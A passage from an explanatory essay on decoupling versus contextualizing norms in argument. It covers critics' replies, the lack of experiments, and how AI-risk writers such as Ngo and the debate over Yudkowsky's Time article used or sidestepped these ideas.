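Davis admits that he can't explain what makes a fact relevant, and this matters more than he suggests. Della's case is easy because she and her aunt both want Della to be safe, but Harris and Klein didn't agree on what their conversation was for. Harris could say that slavery is irrelevant to whether a gap in test scores has genetic causes, Klein could say that it is highly relevant to how Americans will use the claim, and both would be right. Asking them "relevant to what?" would have been better than asking whether they were decouplers, but it wouldn't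 have ended the argument.

### What the reviewers said

The main objection to Davis came from a member who posts as mr-hire, who thought Davis had attacked a straw man by treating contextualizing as a matter of implicature. A person may hear the statistic about murderers, draw no conclusion about what the speaker meant, and still expect it to encourage stereotyping, because other people will use it to justify what they already wanted to believe. Speakers also have to think about how others will quote them and how a quotation will affect the groups they belong to. A disclaimer cancels an implicature, but it doesn't stop other people from using or quoting a statement in these ways.

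This is a good objection, and it fits Klein better than Davis's account does. Klein was still worried about the effects even though Harris had supplied plenty of disclaimers.

Arnold defended the distinction on different grounds. He read Leong as describing the clashes of norms that people run into, without saying which norms were good. If one common way of talking really is dangerous, he argued, people need a word for it. He also thought the neutral wording helped introduce decoupling to people who don't normally do it, since they would stop listening if someone began by telling them they were wrong. He saw Davis's post as building on the distinction rather than rejecting it.

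Davis replied that a label can make things worse if it covers two very different things. Some requests for context make a discussion clearer, as when a critic points out that an author has refuted only a weak version of the opposing view, so readers will wrongly assume no stronger version exists. In other requests, the critic complains that a belief would have bad effects, whether or not it is true. Somebody who learns to call both "contextualizing" will find it harder to accept the first kind and refuse the second.

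Another reviewer said that Davis had dissolved a false choice between answering for every implication of a true statement and answering for none, and that this false choice was common long before Nerst or Leong wrote about it. Davis opposed including the post in the site's collection of the best writing from 2019. He called it a defensive piece that would have had no reason to exist if the idea it attacked had been less popular.

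Tabarrok (2024), in *A High Decoupling Failure*, kept the distinction but offered medically assisted dying as a case where decoupling gives the wrong answer. A high-decoupler compares two worlds that differ only in whether the law permits it. If people's preferences are the same in both, an extra option can't leave them worse off, because they will take it only if they prefer it to the alternatives. The world with the option therefore looks better to the high-decoupler.

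Tabarrok accepts this reasoning but asks how the law came to be different. In a democracy, somebody had to campaign for it, and a campaign changes attitudes to suicide as well as the law. That cultural change might matter far more than the legal one. He doesn't say in which direction or take a side on assisted dying. He still thinks high decoupling is correct "far more often than not".

Davis could accept all of this without using the word "decoupling". The comparison of two worlds left out a cause that affects the result, so the missing context was relevant. Tabarrok's label does add a prediction, that people used to holding everything else constant are likely to make this mistake. But he gives no data to support it, or to support his claim that decoupling is unrelated to whether someone is on the left or the right.

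### The missing experiments

No published study appears to have tested whether people divide into decouplers and contextualizers as Nerst described. Stanovich's experiments don't settle the question because, as Keer noted on Drossbucket, Nerst had something much broader in mind. By 2021 it wasn't clear what a researcher should measure. When Nerst was asked on Narratives to explain decoupling, he told the history of the term and concluded that he no longer knew what it meant.

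Arnold's rough idea for finding out was to collect many discussions and apply factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few underlying traits behind a large number of measurements. He expected the work to be expensive but not confusing. He guessed that a decoupling trait would show up, since only a small group of people habitually check statements one at a time. He was much less sure that contextualizing was a single trait. Researchers could also check whether a person's demands for disclaimers depend mostly on whose side a claim hurts, as Davis's two characters suggest.

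There is no trial of teaching the idea either, though Singal said in his profile that only experiments could show whether training helps. Nerst's definition of success would make such a trial fairly easy to design. Researchers could teach half the group about the common pitfalls, have people argue in pairs, and then ask each person to summarize the other's view until the other agreed that the summary was accurate.

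The evidence so far is anecdotal and mixed. Quinn Lewandowski, who took part in the Narratives interview, had sent Nerst's article to a philosophy professor in college and found it helped him explain his reactions to what they were reading. Nerst said in the same conversation that people were using the idea "as a weapon against each other", which he disliked.

He had doubts about training too. He habitually looks for other ways to interpret what people say, but he wasn't sure he could recommend the habit, because it makes it harder to enjoy being part of a group. He also pointed out that schools teach children mathematics for ten years, yet many grow up unable to think in mathematical terms. He didn't know how anyone would do better at teaching an idea like "people are different".

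## How have people who write about AI risk used Nerst's ideas?

Among writers on AI risk, Richard Ngo has probably made the fullest use of Nerst's ideas, though at second hand. Ngo, an AI researcher then at OpenAI, posted *Policy discussions follow strong contextualizing norms* on LessWrong on 1 April 2023 to explain why people who say one disaster would be worse than another can seem to be recommending the second. He quotes Leong's original definitions of the two norms and doesn't mention Nerst.

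AI risk had just become front-page news. In late March an open letter had called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong and has warned for years that superhuman AI could kill everyone, replied in Time that six months was far too short. He wrote in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023) that making such systems safe could very reasonably take thirty years or more. The article was soon raised at a White House press briefing.

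Ngo's post mentions neither the letter nor the article, but many of the comments under it are about the article.

### When a comparison sounds like a plan

Ngo begins with settings where people can compare outcomes without recommending anything, such as LessWrong and axiology, the study of which outcomes are better or worse. A philosopher can say that a child's accidental death is worse than an old person's murder, other things being equal, without colleagues suspecting a plan to murder old people to save children. The colleagues assume that other rules limit what anyone may do.

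Under contextualizing norms, listeners can take the same remark as partial support for murder unless the speaker qualifies it. Ngo thinks policy debate usually follows these norms. If a speaker says X is worse than Y, listeners may reasonably conclude that the speaker would bring about Y to avoid X.

He sees both bad and good reasons for this. The bad reason is that people in politics avoid bare statements, which are easy for opponents to attack. The good reasons are the tricks a dishonest speaker could use if everyone had to take statements in isolation. The speaker could build a stereotype out of true stories about a group's least typical members, or lure an opponent into saying something the media will predictably garble. The speaker could also keep the discussion on hypotheticals that put the whole burden of proof on opponents, then claim to be just asking questions.

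These are defenses against people who argue in bad faith, so they justify the norm much better in an election campaign than in a working group whose members trust each other. Ngo leaves open how far the norm is good and is more interested in how people used to decoupling can make themselves understood.

He takes war as his main example. Someone might believe that a certain outcome would be worse than a war and still refuse to start the war:

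- They may think it wrong to start a war, whatever it would achieve.
- Supporting one war may make other wars, which they don't support, more likely.
- People may have given them the power to start a war only because they trusted them not to use it.
- Many people may disagree with them about the facts or have different values, and everyone could end up worse off if each person in that position acted alone.

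A listener can't tell any of this from the comparison alone, so Ngo advises people used to decoupling to explain that they are setting such constraints aside, especially in public. This takes effort, and he accepts that some people will decide a statement is no longer worth making. He doesn't consider that dishonest. He points out that decouplers also need great care to say some things, such as that somebody is arguing in bad faith.

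Ngo's examples are invented, so they don't show how often policy audiences mishear people in this way. He also applies the contrast to a different kind of claim from the factual one Harris and Klein were arguing about. It takes several assumptions to get from a claim about genes to a welfare policy. It takes far fewer to get from "a war would be less bad" to "we should risk a war", particularly when people are talking in order to decide what to do. Davis's account of relevance can explain this without two sets of norms, since people who are choosing a policy assume that a comparison is relevant to the choice.

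### "Some risk of nuclear exchange"

Yudkowsky's article contained a good test case. He wanted governments to state openly that preventing extinction by AI matters more than preventing a full nuclear exchange. He also wanted allied nuclear countries to say that they would "run some risk of nuclear exchange" if necessary to reduce the danger from large training runs, the computations that produce new AI models.

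The first statement ranks two disasters, as Ngo's examples do, but the second recommends a policy. Readers who thought Yudkowsky would accept some risk of nuclear war understood him correctly, but those who thought he wanted one had mistaken his ranking for a plan.

One commenter under Ngo's post denied that norms had anything to do with the misreading. To follow "X would imply Y", a person has to keep X, Y and the connection between them in mind at once. The commenter thought most people can't do this reliably without slowing down or drawing a diagram, so they lose the connection and think the speaker asserted both X and Y. Yudkowsky's sentence makes sense to readers who already know how deterrence works, because nuclear powers threaten nuclear war over many things that are less bad than nuclear war, hoping never to fight one. Other readers replace the sentence with a simpler one, which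 in this case was crazy.

The same commenter conceded that a short lecture on international relations would have improved the article. But the commenter argued that making a habit of such simplification would be catastrophic, because nobody can work out how to make AI safe without discussing very complicated things.

A reply said that Yudkowsky's Time article needed better wording, not a lecture. It called "run some risk" vague and argued that most smart people who spent five minutes looking for the sentences most dangerous to misread would have picked the ones about nuclear war, so the misreading was "avoidable if actually trying". It added that the research itself did not need to be simplified, since researchers can discuss hard problems in one place and publish plainer statements in another. This seems right about the Time article, though it is hard to know whether the clarifying notes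 Yudkowsky later wrote on Twitter would have prevented the row if he had included them from the start.

Another reply is more damaging to the contrast itself. Read in isolation, Yudkowsky's sentence mentions only an unspecified risk of nuclear war, so readers who took it to be about deterrence had supplied that idea themselves. On this view, his defenders relied on context as much as his critics did, but they used a different context, partly because they had read more of his work.

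Another commenter doubted that working memory was the problem, suggesting that people can often follow a conditional about something they care about but won't consider a premise they are sure is false. If so, they should struggle only with conditionals whose premises they reject, whereas people with too little working memory should struggle with complicated conditionals on any subject. Nobody in the thread had data on this.

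Another commenter thought many critics had understood Yudkowsky well enough but rejected how far he would go to slow AI down. The commenter somewhat weakened this point by describing him as "okay" with airstrikes that lead to global nuclear war. A different reader objected that Yudkowsky had neither said nor believed this.

The commenters also argued about a tweet by Yudkowsky. Asked how many people could be allowed to die to prevent artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, he had answered that there should be enough survivors to form "a viable reproductive population, with room to spare". He later deleted the tweet, worried that some people would take it as support for a nuclear first strike. One commenter agreed that he wasn't advocating a first strike, but thought the tweet showed he would trade nuclear devastation for preventing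 AGI. Another replied that this was literally one of Ngo's examples, in which someone ranks outcomes without saying what anyone should do.

Clearing this up didn't end the argument. One critic accepted that nuclear devastation would be preferable if AGI were certain to kill everyone, but called the certainty "a bit scandalous". Someone on the other side said certainty wasn't necessary, because the choice was between a risk of one disaster and a risk of the other. By then they disagreed about how likely AGI is to kill everyone, which more careful phrasing in Time wouldn't have settled.

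Ngo's advice also has drawbacks. One reader who agreed with it saw a case for speaking the same way to every audience, because people can more easily learn how to interpret someone who does. Another pointed out that a threat deters only if the other side believes it. If a government explained that it was only ranking outcomes and might not act on the ranking, it would lose much of the deterrence it wanted.

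Ngo closes by observing that in international affairs, people can openly propose using force to back a measure with wide support, but they strongly condemn calls for individuals to use violence. He urges readers to respect that taboo and not to confuse lawful force with unlawful force. He doesn't apply this distinction to the article, but it suits it well, because Yudkowsky was writing about what states should do.

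### Smaller uses

At least nine of the pages that link to Leong's *Decoupling vs Contextualizing Norms* concern AI. Three of these are about gender or caste, including an announcement of a program for women in AI alignment research. The others vary a good deal in how much they rely on the idea.

Tom Chivers, who has written a book about the rationalists and AI risk, credited Nerst in an UnHerd article about eugenics rather than AI (Chivers, 2020). *Book review*, a LessWrong post, describes his book, *The AI Does Not Hate You* (2019), as a sympathetic portrayal of the rationalists with a well-organized explanation of why some of them fear AI.

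Oliver Sourbut, an AI safety researcher, linked to Leong's page in *Careless talk on US-China AI competition?* (2023), where he complained about a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. The newsletter described "China" as trying to keep its access to advanced chips by smuggling them, buying chips just under the legal limit and investing in its own industry. Sourbut asked who this "China" was, since no single body was doing all three. He also wrote that Google cares more about Microsoft's supply of chips than about Alibaba's. Writing that the US and China are competing for chips doesn't deny this, but it suggests that rivalry within each country hardly matters. He also feared that us-versus-them language would make cooperation harder.

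The newsletter's Aidan O'Gara agreed that "China" was ambiguous. He rewrote the passage to say that the American company Nvidia had designed a chip just below the limits to sell legally in China, and he cut the sentence about the two countries competing. Another reader, Stephen Clare, accepted much of the complaint but thought Sourbut underestimated governments. He cited American export controls and Chinese subsidies of perhaps $150 billion.

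This was a successful disagreement by Nerst's standard, though the participants didn't use his vocabulary. In the post, Sourbut uses the term "implicature", which Davis had borrowed from Grice, and never "decoupling" or "contextualizing". It probably helped that Sourbut objected to particular sentences and paired his complaint about harm with one about accuracy, so O'Gara could address both with the same edit.

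Somebody used Leong's term in the opposite direction after a public debate in Canada in June 2023. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued for the motion that AI research poses an existential threat, and the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued against it. Before the debate, 92 percent of the audience said they could change their minds, but support for the motion fell only from 67 to 64 percent.

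On LessWrong, in the comments on *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023), one person complained that when people worried about extinction are told that AI is already killing people, they brush this aside by answering that it might kill everyone. Another commenter compared people who raise current harms to people who expect an approaching comet to miss the Earth and so talk about its glare hurting sensitive eyes. In this commenter's view, anyone who raises the smaller harm has already assumed that the larger one won't happen. A third replied that people can think about lesser matters even with an apocalypse on the way, and objected to an "implied contextualizing norm" that would make this harder.

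The complaint seems to be aimed at the comet argument, which makes the person worried about extinction the contextualizer. In the row over Time, people with the same worry had asked for a decoupled reading. This fits Davis's invented characters, which suggest that a person's demand for context can depend on which claim is being discussed. Nerst's idea of signal and corrective might have served the first commenter better, because both sides in that version accept both harms but disagree about which is the main point.

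In July 2025, a LessWrong member used the term "contextualizing" more loosely while trying to summarize *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation about how fast AI will change the world. Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI risk, thinks the change could come within a few years and with little warning. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, expects it to take decades. The summary, *A distillation of Ajeya Cotra and Arvind Narayanan* (2025), quotes Narayanan at length because its writer found his views hard to break into separate statements and attributed this to contextualizing norms.

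One difficult passage was about whether an AI could run a successful company. Narayanan wasn't sure the idea made sense, because success in business means having an advantage over competitors, and competitors could use a copy of the same AI. The writer thought Narayanan was either saying something obviously false or starting from different assumptions.

Narayanan thinks the ability to run a company depends on what everyone else can do, so it can't be defined for one AI on its own. His argument has nothing to do with stigma or a speaker's responsibility for a claim's history. Calling it "contextualizing" makes some sense, but this moves the word's meaning back toward the holistic thinking that Constantin had contrasted with decoupling.

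The label may also make ordinary precision look like a habit of mind. Cotra asked Narayanan whether he would support a pause in AI development if a trial showed that AI could talk random high school students through making smallpox. He said he might, provided that freely available models weren't just as capable, since otherwise a pause wouldn't stop attackers. The writer had seen no obvious disagreement between the two when skimming the conversation, but formed a rough model of what each believed after reading it closely. The close reading probably contributed more to that model than the label did.

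### Other explanations

The word "erisology" doesn't appear to have caught on in debates about AI, and people who try to explain those debates often do so without Nerst's contrast. In *Munk AI debate* (2023), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes looks for the crux of the Canadian debate. He imagines an opponent who cares more about present harms than about an AI catastrophe. This opponent gives eight billion lives their full weight but thinks the chance of losing them is "1-in-a-gazillion", where Byrnes might say 10 percent. Byrnes is delighted that they now know what to argue about.

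A commenter on Byrnes's post suggested that people "decouple concerns", meaning that they should narrow the scope of the argument and take one worry at a time. The commenter listed "decoupling" beside mathematical terms such as "domain" and "image". The word is common enough in technical writing that its use alone isn't evidence of Nerst's influence.

Miessler (2023), in *Thoughts on the Eliezer vs. Hotz AI Safety Debate*, made a similar complaint about a debate between Yudkowsky and the programmer George Hotz. In his view, about 90 percent of it was heated rather than enlightening. He wanted the two to take one disagreement at a time, state their positions, listen to a rebuttal and decide whether they had resolved it before moving on.

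*Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, examines arguments about AI risk on Lex Fridman's podcast. It sorts the differences between pessimists and optimists into premises about definitions, facts, causes and morals. The paper also resembles the older tradition of stasis theory, which includes most of these categories. The categories have an advantage here over Nerst's contrast between people who decouple and people who don't, because two people who both decouple can still disagree about what causes what.

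The essay *AI Risks* (2023), on the website of the security expert Bruce Schneier, takes the opposite approach. It advises readers to look past what the factions in the AI debate claim and consider what their views would lead to, and it treats the dispute as partly a contest over power and resources. That contest is relevant to lawmakers, who have to decide who will control AI as well as whose forecast is right, though a decoupler might say that bringing it up changes the subject.

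Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares put much less weight on explaining disagreement. In *But experts don't all agree about the risks*, on the companion website to their book about AI and extinction, they acknowledge that well-known scientists such as LeCun and Andrew Ng reject their view. They recommend reading each side's arguments and judging them directly, and would treat any explanation of why the disagreement persists as "an afterthought".
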